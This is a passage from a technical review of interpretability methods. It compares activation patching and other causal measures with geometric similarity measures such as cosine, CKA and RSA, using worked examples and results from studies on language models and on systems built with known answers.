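Take an activation with two numbers, where the output depends only on the second. The first number is 4 in the donor run and 0 in the target run, and the second is 0 in both. Copying the whole activation changes nothing, and neither does copying either number alone. But suppose that a researcher patches along the diagonal direction $d = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. The difference between the runs is $\Delta = (4, 0)$, so the target's activation becomes

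$$\hat h = (0,0) + (d\cdot\Delta)\,d = \frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (2,2)$$

and the output changes by 2. The first number is disconnected, because it differs between the runs but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but doesn't vary. The diagonal patch uses the difference in one to move the other. DAS looks for subspaces whose patches have the intended effect, so it can easily find such a direction.

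MLP layers offer many opportunities for this. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues studied prompts that mention Mary and John and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, where the model should fill in "Mary". They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They found a similar effect in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

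They concluded that subspace patching can still work in some cases. They also found a direction for name order in the residual stream, which further experiments confirmed, and they argue that patches there are less prone to the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagreed with the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see such directions as real facts about distributed representations. The example gives this view some support, since the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ have effects of +2 and −2, and one could say that the model contains two pathways that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is equivalent but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs. On either description, copying the whole activation has no effect, so a successful patch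 along $d$ is poor evidence that the output normally depends on this difference.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the test for illusions, which discards the part of a direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero and checks whether the rest has a similar effect. They apply it to a toy network that copies its input $x$, with hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and an output equal to twice the second number plus the third. Only the third number carries the signal to the output, so patching it should be a valid intervention. If the donor input is 5 and the target input is 1, this patch gives an output of 5. The test keeps only $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ from this direction, and patching along that gives 1.8, so the test would reject a good direction.

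That result depends on vector length. The patch formula assumes a direction of length 1, and $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to length 1 to widen the gap, but the output becomes 5 and the gap disappears. The direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which Makelov and colleagues regard as illusory, also passes the test after rescaling, and both directions fail without it. The test doesn't separate the good direction from the bad one with or without rescaling, so the criticism holds for this toy network, though not for the reason given.

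The evidence from real models is also weaker than the algebraic argument. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP directions changed the model's answer to the predicted name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, while GPT-2 does the task correctly in 91.6 per cent of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had measured the change in the logit difference, which can be substantial even if the answer stays the same.

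Grant and colleagues later classified the problem as a form of divergence, since ordinary inputs by definition don't vary along a dormant direction. Huang and Hahn (2025) still use subspace patching to evaluate their method in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, but they address the objection.

### Backup components

Backup components contribute little on an ordinary run but become active when another component stops working. Disabling a component may therefore have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Thomas McGrath and others, which showed that backups can hide real dependences in large language models even when researchers patch whole components.

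Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the logit difference for "petit". When a researcher removes it, a later head that had been adding nothing starts to add 2.5. The measured effect is only 0.5, although the first head contributes the full 3 on an ordinary run. Redundant heads also hide a dependence, but a researcher can find both copies in the activations from ordinary runs. A backup head like the later one is inactive on those runs, so a geometric measure would not reveal it either.

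One remedy is to hold later components at their clean outputs during the ablation, which would make the effect 3 in this example. But this also blocks any normal influence the first head has through those components, so it measures only the head's direct effect. Another option is to ablate the suspected backup along with the head, which requires knowing which component to suspect.

Backups also complicate the simplest check for dormant pathways. If patching a subspace of a component has an effect but patching the whole component does not, the subspace result may be an illusion, or a backup may have masked the effect of the larger patch.

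### Edits in the wrong place

A mistake in the code can produce false effects and false absences in the same experiment. In GPT-2 small, each attention layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The layer multiplies these by an output matrix that mixes all the heads:

$$\text{attention output} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} z_i W_O^{(i)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the output of head $i$ and $W_O^{(i)}$ is its part of the matrix. Removing the third head requires setting $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code that Huang found in an existing project instead zeroed the third group of 64 numbers after the multiplication. This removes a small piece of every head's contribution and leaves most of the third head's contribution in place.

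Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads, using the word-copying task. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. Two random sets of five would have no overlap about 84 per cent of the time, so the faulty version was about as useful as random choice for finding important heads. In the smaller model DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five heads again did not overlap.

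Random controls may not reveal this kind of error. Some groups of output numbers matter more than others, so the "heads" that the faulty code ranks highest could still beat a random selection on new examples. Huang instead tests the code directly, checking that the edit zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that removing the edit restores the original output exactly.

### Output scores that disagree

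The same intervention can seem to have a small or very large effect depending on the output score. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tended to be active together, removed each group and compared the damage with that from removing five random groups of the same size. In one experiment, Xu removed nine heads from Pythia 1B while it predicted ordinary text. Loss, the negative log-probability of the right token, rose by 0.05, which was 1.95 standard deviations above the average for the random groups. The logit of the right token fell by 3.00, which was 52.5 standard deviations below the random-group average.

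Xu concludes that the nine heads matter but that later layers compensate for their loss. The numbers don't require this explanation. Write $\ell_j$ for the logit of token $j$. Then

$$\text{loss} = \log\sum_j e^{\ell_j} - \ell_{\text{right}}$$

If the loss rose by 0.05 while the right token's logit fell by 3.00, the first term of the loss, the log-sum-exp of all the logits, must have fallen by 2.95 on average. The right token and its competitors therefore shared almost all of the drop, and lowering every logit by the same amount doesn't change any probability. The fall in accuracy, from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent, is better evidence that the heads affect the model's predictions.

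A standard deviation estimated from only five random groups of heads is unreliable. In the model OLMo 1B, removing one group of heads raised the loss by 1.44, which was 36.4 standard deviations above the random groups. Removing another group on a different task raised the loss by 1.85, which was only 1.83 standard deviations above them. The random groups happened to have very similar effects in the first experiment and varied widely in the second. With five random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6 in both experiments.

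An effect can also be large but have the wrong sign. OLMoE-1B-7B sends different inputs through different sets of weights, and Xu found 22 heads that were active together on one type of input. If these heads formed a circuit for that type, removing them should have raised the loss on those inputs. Instead, the loss fell by 0.65 on those inputs and by 1.25 on the others. Removing random heads also lowered the loss, by 0.08 and 0.20 respectively. A researcher who looked only at the size of the effect would have taken it as strong evidence for the circuit.

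Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the logit difference. But the logit difference can miss a change that affects only other tokens, and accuracy can miss changes near its floor or ceiling. Agreement between several scores is therefore more convincing than a large effect on one.

### What patching one site can establish

Suppose patching one attention head raises the logit difference by 0.5. Researchers who build a circuit from such results usually assume that the head would still add 0.5 if an earlier head changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one site at a time generally can't test this assumption.

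Let $a$ summarise the output of the earlier head, A, and $b$ that of the later head, B. In the simplest case, B responds to A along a straight line, $b = ma + c$. Patching A moves the model along this line. Patching B changes $b$ but leaves $a$ at its clean value, $a_0$. Every state that the experiment can reach therefore lies on one of two lines, and the interaction term

$$g(a,b) = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

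is zero on both. For example, let $a_0 = 0$, $m = 1$ and $c = 0$. Then $g$ is 0 at (2, 2), which the model reaches when the researcher patches A, and at (0, 5), which it reaches when the researcher patches B. At (2, 5), which requires patching both, $g$ is 6. Two mechanisms that differ only by a multiple of $g$ give the same results in every single-site experiment but different results when both heads change.

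How much single-site patching can miss depends on how the sites are connected. If the connections are linear, it can't detect 30 per cent of the dimensions of the space of cubic functions of two sites, or 71.4 per cent for five sites. If site A affects site B through the kind of normalisation that transformers use, only interactions of degree 5 or higher can be completely undetectable. If the connection is a simple softmax, no polynomial interaction is completely undetectable. These theorems are about idealised connections and don't show that a whole transformer has mechanisms that single-site patching can't detect.

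In real models, single-site patching could in principle detect every cubic interaction that Kadu and colleagues tested, but it often gave weak evidence. They analysed 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. In 171 of these, the mean square of the interaction $g$ was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites. They chose this analysis after inspecting the data. The comparison is also sensitive to patch strength. Before they matched the range of strengths, 105 runs seemed to contain some interaction that joint patching constrained less well than single-site patching did. Matching reduced this number to nine.

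They then tested the assumption directly with the transport contrast. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the logit difference when A's output is $u$ and B's is $v$, with 0 for the clean output. The contrast is

$$T(u,v) = E_v(u) - E_v(0), \qquad E_v(a) = Y(a,v) - Y(a,0)$$

where $E_v(a)$ is the effect of changing B's output from its clean value to $v$ while A's output is $a$. The contrast is zero when changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. Single-site patching gives only $E_v(0)$. To find $E_v(u)$, the researcher has to patch both heads in one run, and in another patch A while holding B at its clean output.

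Kadu and colleagues measured the contrast in GPT-2's circuit for the "Mary and John" task. In this circuit, heads called Name Movers copy the right name to the output, and earlier S-Inhibition heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name. In the median run, changing an S-Inhibition head altered the Name Mover's effect by 2.62 per cent of its typical size (root mean square). The largest change within each run had a median of 17.4 per cent. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast in all eight templates.

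This result is encouraging for circuit analysis but narrow. The experiment fixed the Name Mover's output, so it didn't test how S-Inhibition heads change what the Name Mover writes, which is their main role in the circuit. A comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of the contrasts were too close to numerical noise. A cubic model fitted to the single-site data couldn't replace the direct test because its typical error in predicting the contrast was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

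Two other preregistered hypotheses in the paper failed. Kadu and colleagues expected that a circuit found with one type of intervention would reproduce the model's behaviour well under that type but much worse under another. Such a result would have strengthened the case that the choice of intervention determines which circuit researchers find. The results didn't meet the criterion for this hypothesis, and the circuits had largely the same components.

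As expected, decoding activations in ways similar to the logit lens revealed distinctive directions that single-site patching barely constrains. But such directions also appeared in a random projection of the activations. The test covered only 12 runs of GPT-2 on one task.

### A stress test for attention heads

Researchers often claim that a head has a particular role because removing it worsens performance on a task, a probe can decode task information from it, and restoring its activation recovers performance. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asks whether such a head also carries an operation that works in another prompt. If so, copying its activation from, for example, a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt should push the model towards adding.

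Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke first looked for attention heads whose removal harmed one type of task more than the others. Probes on these heads identified the task type with 76 to 93 per cent accuracy. Quirke then copied activations between prompts, with four controls.

| Control | What the researcher inserts | What a large effect would suggest |
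|---|---|---|
| Same computation | An activation from a prompt that asks for the same operation in a different form | The patch carries general context |
| Same answer | An activation from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation | The patch carries the answer, not the operation |
| Same prompt | The target prompt's own activation | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
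| Matched random | A random change of the same size | Any change of that size would do |

The same-prompt control should have almost no effect. The random control serves the same purpose as equal-norm random directions do in steering. The other two controls are stricter because their donors are real activations similar to the donor being tested.

Qwen's results on clock times show why the controls matter. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 in other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation on the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing that head. Copying its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209, but the same-computation control raised it by 1.338. The patch had moved general information about the prompt,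 which without the control would have been mistaken for a successful transfer.

No head or group of heads passed the full test. Quirke reports eight representative cases where restoring activations on the prompt repaired most of the damage. In five of them, copying the activation to another prompt changed the log-probability of the donor's answer by between −0.21 and +0.001. In the other three, the effects were broad rather than specific to the operation.

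Some of these failures could be false absences. The target prompt still states its own operation, and other heads can read it, so changing one or a few heads may not be enough to override it. The positive controls leave this possibility open. Adding a known function vector to Qwen raised success on a comparison task from 26.7 to 80.0 per cent when the prompt didn't specify the operation, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation.

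Quirke also trained three small transformers on addition and subtraction. Only one formed a compact internal state that could override the instruction. In that model, the intervention succeeded 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest random control. The method can therefore detect an override, but this state was in the residual stream of a toy model, not the attention heads of a large one.

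A further experiment gave Qwen problems such as $(a+b)\times c$, where the inner operation was easy to decode. In 32 trials each way, adding the direction for the opposite operation never produced that operation's answer. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends up to 10.9 per cent, so a large effect is unlikely for that direction at that layer.

The main transfer test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task and incomplete confidence intervals. It is good evidence that transfer can fail even when information is readable, removal causes damage and repair succeeds. It doesn't show that these models lack a transferable representation of the operation, which could be in the MLP layers, in the residual stream or spread across many heads.

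## How do the measures perform where the right answer is known?

Causal measures have generally done better than geometric ones on systems that researchers built or deliberately changed, but both kinds make serious errors. Standard similarity scores failed to detect large deliberate changes. Wrong explanations scored well on standard causal measures, and the worse of two circuits sometimes scored higher. Some of these tests also define the right answer in terms of interventions, which favours causal measures.

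These tests serve as positive controls. In an ordinary language model, nobody knows whether English and French opposites share a mechanism, so when cosine similarity and patching disagree, there is no known answer to check them against. But if a researcher compiles a program into a transformer's weights, the program is the mechanism. The researcher can then write one correct and one incorrect explanation of the transformer and test whether a measure gives them different scores. In a weaker version, the researcher changes a network's training in a known way and tests whether the measure detects a difference. The researcher then knows that the two networks differ in some respect, but doesn't fully know how either one works.

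### Simulated systems with planted errors

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator–prey population, a computer processor and a small compiled transformer. It pairs each system with a correct high-level explanation and incorrect alternatives. For a circuit of transistors, for example, the correct explanation is a network of logic gates.

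An explanation is a valid causal abstraction if intervening on it gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the system. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the explanation, $\mathcal{M}$ the system and $\tau$ a map that translates the system's states into the explanation's variables. The researcher sets a variable in the explanation (intervention $\nu$), puts the corresponding parts of the system into a matching state (intervention $\mu$), and measures the discrepancy

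$$\mathrm{error}(\nu,\mu) = D\Big(\mathcal{E}\big(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\nu)\big),\ \tau\big(\mathcal{M}(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(\mu))\big)\Big)$$

where $D$ is a distance between the two results for the variables $Y$. The causal abstraction error (CAE), which Méloux and colleagues introduce, averages this over many interventions. It also randomly disturbs the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, as the explanation implies, the disturbance should change nothing.

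Interchange intervention accuracy is an older measure that resembles activation patching. It measures how often the system and the explanation give the same output after the same swap between runs is made in both. Méloux and colleagues planted six errors to compare these measures.

| Planted error | Interchange accuracy | CAE without disturbing omitted parts | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted variable affects the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
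| Two omitted variables form a backup path | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| An intermediate variable has the wrong value | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The explanation adds a causal link that doesn't exist | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The explanation is wrong only for values that ordinary inputs never produce | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The explanation leaves out a real causal link | Missed | Detected | Detected |

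Interchange accuracy therefore missed four errors, including two that simpler versions of CAE detected. For example, in the case with the wrong intermediate value, the system computes $m = 2x$ and then $z = m + 3$. The incorrect explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$, so both give $z = 2x + 3$. If a researcher copies $m$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, the copied value is 10 in the system and 15 in the explanation, but both output 13. Setting $m$ to 6 in both exposes the error, because the system then outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7.

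Two of the other results for interchange accuracy are harder to explain. In theory, swapping values between ordinary runs should reveal when an explanation leaves out a real causal link, because the swap changes the system's output but not the explanation's. It should also use only values that ordinary inputs produce. The benchmark results show the opposite in both cases, so this measure's poor result may partly reflect how Méloux and colleagues implemented it.

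RSA and probing accuracy did not consistently separate valid from invalid explanations in the six experiments. This was almost guaranteed, because Méloux and colleagues chose errors that ordinary observation can't reveal. The experiments show that a measure computed from ordinary runs can miss a wrong explanation, but not how often this happens. Causal abstraction measures also did best on the benchmark as a whole, but that result is partly circular too, because the benchmark counts an explanation as valid if it predicts the effects of interventions.

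For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect an invalid explanation, but rare errors take more to detect. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss the error is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent at roughly $n = 3/p$. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern in compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence. Their wrong explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest, and the number of interventions they needed grew in proportion to the sequence length. By the same formula, an error that affects one prompt in 1,000 would take about 3,000 interventions to find.

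### Sparse autoencoders trained on known features

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested cosine similarity on a toy model whose true features were known. The model compressed 32 features into eight numbers and kept only 22 of the features. Bal then trained sparse autoencoders with 128 units to recover them. A good one allowed four active units per input, and a deliberately degraded one allowed 13.

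Each unit has encoder weights, which determine whether it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction when it does. Bal matched every feature to the unit whose decoder vector had the highest absolute cosine with it, and counted 0.90 or more as a successful recovery. The causal test presented inputs that contained only one feature, switched off the matched unit and calculated

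$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{fall in that feature's output}}{\text{average change in the other outputs}}$$

The median specificity was 168.8 in the good autoencoder and zero in the degraded one. Across both, cosine correlated at 0.657 with the logarithm of specificity, so better geometric matches tended to be better causal matches. But feature 20 in the degraded autoencoder had a cosine of 0.92 with a unit that never fired in 500 inputs containing the feature, so switching that unit off could not change anything.

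The correlation of 0.657 pools a good autoencoder with a degraded one, so it may partly reflect the difference between them. Bal later retrained both with a fully repeatable procedure and calculated the correlation separately for each, leaving out units that never fired. It was 0.859 in the good autoencoder and 0.471 in the degraded one. Cosine was therefore a worse guide in the autoencoder that most needed checking, although these correlations come from only 21 and 18 features.

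The rate at which good matches are causally inert is less certain. In the first experiment, 17 of the 22 matched units in the degraded autoencoder never fired. Bal's abstract presents this 77 per cent as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but that figure covers all 22 matches, whatever their cosine. After retraining, 18 features passed the threshold in the degraded autoencoder, and three of their matched units never fired. In the good autoencoder, all 22 passed and two of their matched units never fired. The degraded design had earlier recovered only 11 per cent of features on average, so these counts depend heavily on the training run.

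All five silent matches in the retrained autoencoders occurred because the absolute cosine discards the sign. The toy model represented some pairs of features as opposite directions along a single axis, which saves space. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine of −0.9998. The good autoencoder learned one unit for that axis, which fired for feature 1 and never for feature 8, but the absolute cosine was nearly 1 for both. A signed cosine, which is also a geometric measure, would have been close to −1 for feature 8 and would have ruled out the match.

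Ablation and steering also gave opposite results for these units. Removing the unit had no effect on feature 8, but forcing it to a negative value raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the others. The encoder never produces negative values, so the steering result relied on a state that doesn't occur when the autoencoder runs normally.

The built system also helped find mistakes in the causal test. An early version of Bal's steering code always pushed units in the positive direction, and it returned an effect of exactly zero for a match with a negative sign. A check on a small model with a known answer exposed the error.

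### Networks with a changed internal organisation

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) changed how networks divide work among their neurons without changing their accuracy. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and for some of them added a training term that made neurons with the same preferred digit respond more alike. Both kinds of network were right about 98.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared 20 networks of each kind with ordinary ones.

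| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary training | Clustered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The Procrustes score, which measures how closely one set of activations can be rotated to fit another, did not change significantly, and neither did the RSA and CKA scores. Only the Gromov–Wasserstein score, which compares distances between neurons, fell sharply. Two neurons are close if they respond similarly to the same images.

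A small example shows why the other scores stayed the same. Suppose one neuron responds only to threes and another only to eights, so the digits' activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both digits, but the distance and angle between the digits haven't changed. RSA, CKA and Procrustes are designed to be unaffected by such rotations.

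Whether the scores were wrong depends on whether the networks' mechanisms differed. If the next layer undoes a rotation, the network arguably does the same computation in different coordinates. Bertram and colleagues give some evidence of a deeper difference. On heavily blurred images, the clustered networks were 28.2 per cent accurate and the ordinary ones 31.8 per cent, and gradient-based estimates suggested that different digits shared fewer neurons in the clustered networks. But they did not intervene on the networks, and they say their method does not identify causal circuits.

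The Gromov–Wasserstein score succeeded and is geometric, so the result also doesn't show that geometric measures fail in general. Its success is unsurprising, since the added training term directly changed the similarity between neurons that the score measures.

### Similarity scores on models with different training

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of geometric measures, comparing 24 of them on 14 architectures for graphs, language and images. Two of its six tests are based on the models' predictions. Pairs of models that differ more in accuracy, or in their individual outputs, should have less similar representations. The other four tests are based on how the models were built or trained. Three of these compare groups of models whose training data differ in the proportion of random labels, in the shortcuts they contain, or in the amount of augmentation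 (altered copies of the training examples), with each test varying one of these. Models in the same group should have more similar representations than models in different groups. In the last test, neighbouring layers of a model should be more similar than distant ones.

The benchmark's example results for CKA show how much performance depends on the model and the test. The scores for labels, shortcuts and augmentation are areas under the precision–recall curve, which reach 1 when a measure separates the groups perfectly. The other scores are rank correlations.

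| What differs between the models or layers | GraphSAGE (graphs) | BERT (language) | ResNet18 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Individual outputs | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Random labels in training | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts in training | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation in training | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Depth of the layer | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The shortcut test comes closest to measuring what a model uses. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial feature to the training data that matched the correct label always, sometimes or no more often than chance, so models could learn to rely on it to different degrees. CKA separated the groups of models perfectly in the graph and image examples but did poorly for BERT, where no measure scored above 0.64. With four groups of five models, random scores would average about 0.21, so 0.38 is better than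 chance but far from reliable.

No measure did well on everything. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The weak correlations with accuracy may understate what the measures can do, because the ten models in each comparison differed only in their random seed and may have had nearly the same accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a model learns. They checked that the models behaved as intended, but two models can behave the same way and work differently inside.

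In an earlier study, *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) tested similarity scores directly against interventions. They removed groups of units from networks and measured how much information a linear decoder could still read and how well the networks still performed. Every similarity score they tested was more sensitive to changes in decodable information than to changes in performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than CCA-based methods, but their advantage was smaller for performance than for decodable information.

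*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) helps explain this by showing mathematically that CKA and CCA measure how well the best linear decoders for two representations agree, averaged over many possible decoding tasks. The network may use only a small part of the information those decoders could read.

Geometric scores have done better at detecting coarse differences between models. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), Procrustes and linear CKA were especially good at telling trained image models from untrained ones. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that scores that preserve the shape of a representation distinguish families of models better than CCA or flexible mappings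 do. But *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reported that CKA and CCA often did poorly in tests against model behaviour, while Procrustes consistently did well.

### Causal scores that prefer the worse circuit

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a behaviour. To score one, they replace every signal from outside the circuit and compare the resulting output probabilities $p_S$ with those of the intact model, $p_M$. A common score, called faithfulness, is

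$$F(S) = -\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $S$ is the circuit and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether this score picks the better of two circuits of equal size. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the same answers as the intact model on new prompts (or, in one task, more often gave a valid answer).

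One study used four tasks in small pretrained language models, including the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 small, and ten small transformers from the InterpBench benchmark, which were built with specified circuits. It swapped some components of each published or specified circuit for others and compared the results. When signals from outside the circuit were replaced with activations from other prompts, the faithfulness measure scored the worse edited circuit higher in 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs in the pretrained models and 0.7 to 16.3 per cent in the InterpBench models. Replacing the signals with zeros raised the rate to 53.4 per cent on a task about comparing years.

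In one InterpBench model, zero replacement gave the edited circuit a higher score than the specified circuit in 71.7 per cent of comparisons. In those cases, the edited circuits agreed with the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. The causal score clearly failed here, because the researchers knew which circuit the model contained.

Most errors from replacing activations with those from other prompts were much less serious. In the pretrained models, the median loss from choosing the wrong edited circuit was one percentage point. The comparison also favours this kind of replacement, since Geng and colleagues used the same method to decide which circuit was better. Using several scoring formulas didn't remove the problem. Among circuits found by automated search in the pretrained models, three scores all ranked the worse one higher in about 8 per cent of comparisons.

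Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which change the inputs the circuit receives. To test this, they took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, faithfulness then ranked the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some reversals might have resulted from any change of signals, although each reversal also had to hold on new prompts.

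### How the two kinds of measure compare

| Test | Geometric measures | Causal measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated systems | RSA and probes did not detect planted errors consistently | Full CAE detected all six errors, interchange accuracy two |
| Autoencoders with known features | Cosine tracked causal specificity, but less well in the degraded autoencoder | Provided the standard; ablation and steering disagreed on five matches |
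| Clustered neurons | RSA, CKA and Procrustes missed the change | None |
| *ReSi* | No measure did well on every test | None |
| Removal of units | Scores followed decodable information more than performance | Provided the standard |
| Circuit recovery | None | Faithfulness sometimes preferred the worse circuit |

Only the experiments on simulated systems tested both geometric and causal measures against an answer that came from neither. Bal's experiment and that of Hayne and colleagues used an intervention as the standard, so they show that geometry can't replace an intervention, but they don't show that the intervention was correct. The circuit results suggest caution about using an ablation as the standard, because it can change the conditions under which the rest of the network operates.

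### Do these results carry over to large trained models?

A measure's failure on a system built with a known answer carries over to large models more easily than a success does. If CKA misses a reorganisation in a digit recogniser, it could miss one in a language model too, because the invariance that causes the failure is part of its formula. This doesn't show how common the problem is in language models, since researchers usually choose the planted change to be hard to detect. A success may depend on conditions that a large model doesn't meet.

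The most important of these is that someone supplies the features. CAE evaluates a given explanation together with a given map from the system to the explanation's variables, and Méloux and colleagues concede that a sufficiently contrived map could make a poor explanation pass. They wrote the maps by hand for their simulated systems. In a large language model, the researcher has to find the map first, often with the kind of probe or direction whose validity is in question.

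Bal also tried the autoencoder test on GPT-2 small, where the true features are unknown. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts, used the difference in average activations as a substitute for each feature, and lowered the cosine threshold from 0.90 to 0.50. Only seven concepts passed, and one of their units never fired. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for one in seven runs from under 1 to 58 per cent, so the result is compatible with almost any rate that Bal found in the toy model. Among the seven, the median specificity of ablation was 1.63, compared with 133.8 in the retrained good autoencoder. One unit was also the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This could be a fault of the autoencoder or of the substitute directions, and we can't tell which from the data.

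Geng and colleagues compared built and pretrained models directly. Faithfulness scores for circuits that automated methods had found were wrong more often in the pretrained models.

| Replacement for outside signals | Wrong choices in pretrained models | Wrong choices in built models |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Average activations | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

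The tasks and candidate circuits also differed between the two groups, so the gap isn't a reliable estimate of how much harder pretrained models are. It is still a reason not to treat error rates from built models as typical. The reference circuits for pretrained models were less dependable too. The specified circuits in InterpBench agreed with their models on at least 97 per cent of answers, while the published circuit for one pretrained model, which completes Python documentation, agreed on only 34 per cent. The "known" answer for a pretrained model is researchers' best analysis so far, and it may be wrong or incomplete.

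The models also differ in size. Geng and colleagues used models no larger than GPT-2 small, and the largest language model in *ReSi* has 1.7 billion parameters. Positive controls can stop working even within this size range, as they did in the feature-removal test on the larger Pythia models.

Researchers can test measures on a more realistic network by planting a known change in a model that has already learned from ordinary data, as Klabunde and colleagues did when they fine-tuned language models on data with shortcuts. The model keeps the redundancy and overlapping features that compiled transformers lack. However, the researchers know only what the training data rewarded, not which components learned it. The test can therefore show that a measure fails to detect reliance on a shortcut, but it can't confirm that a measure has found the mechanism behind that reliance.

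## How should a researcher decide between them?

A researcher should first check that each measure could detect a shared mechanism if there were one. If either couldn't, the researcher can't yet decide between them. If both could, the researcher should test them against something that neither measure defines, preferably the model's ordinary behaviour on inputs that weren't used in either measurement.

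### The circularity problem

If a researcher takes "the model uses this representation" to mean "patching it changes the output", the causal measure is right by definition whenever the two measures disagree. For example, *How Far Can You Steer?* tests whether cosine predicts transfer, which makes transfer the standard. The test could not have shown a fault in transfer, so the weak correlation counts only against cosine.

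A patch alters the model's normal computation, so its effect may not show whether the model normally uses a representation. To recognise when an intervention has given the wrong answer, the researcher needs evidence from outside the intervention.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, describe a related circularity, in which a hypothesis determines which actions count as interventions. In their invented dialogue, Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. When Omar sets B to 5 and finds that A has changed, she replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts his experiment only when the result matches her prediction. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the ordinary data.

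A researcher who believes that English and French opposites share a mechanism can always say that a failed patch missed the right subspace, and keep searching until a patch works. To avoid this, the researcher has to specify in advance which site, subspace and donor will count as a test.

### Candidates for a third criterion

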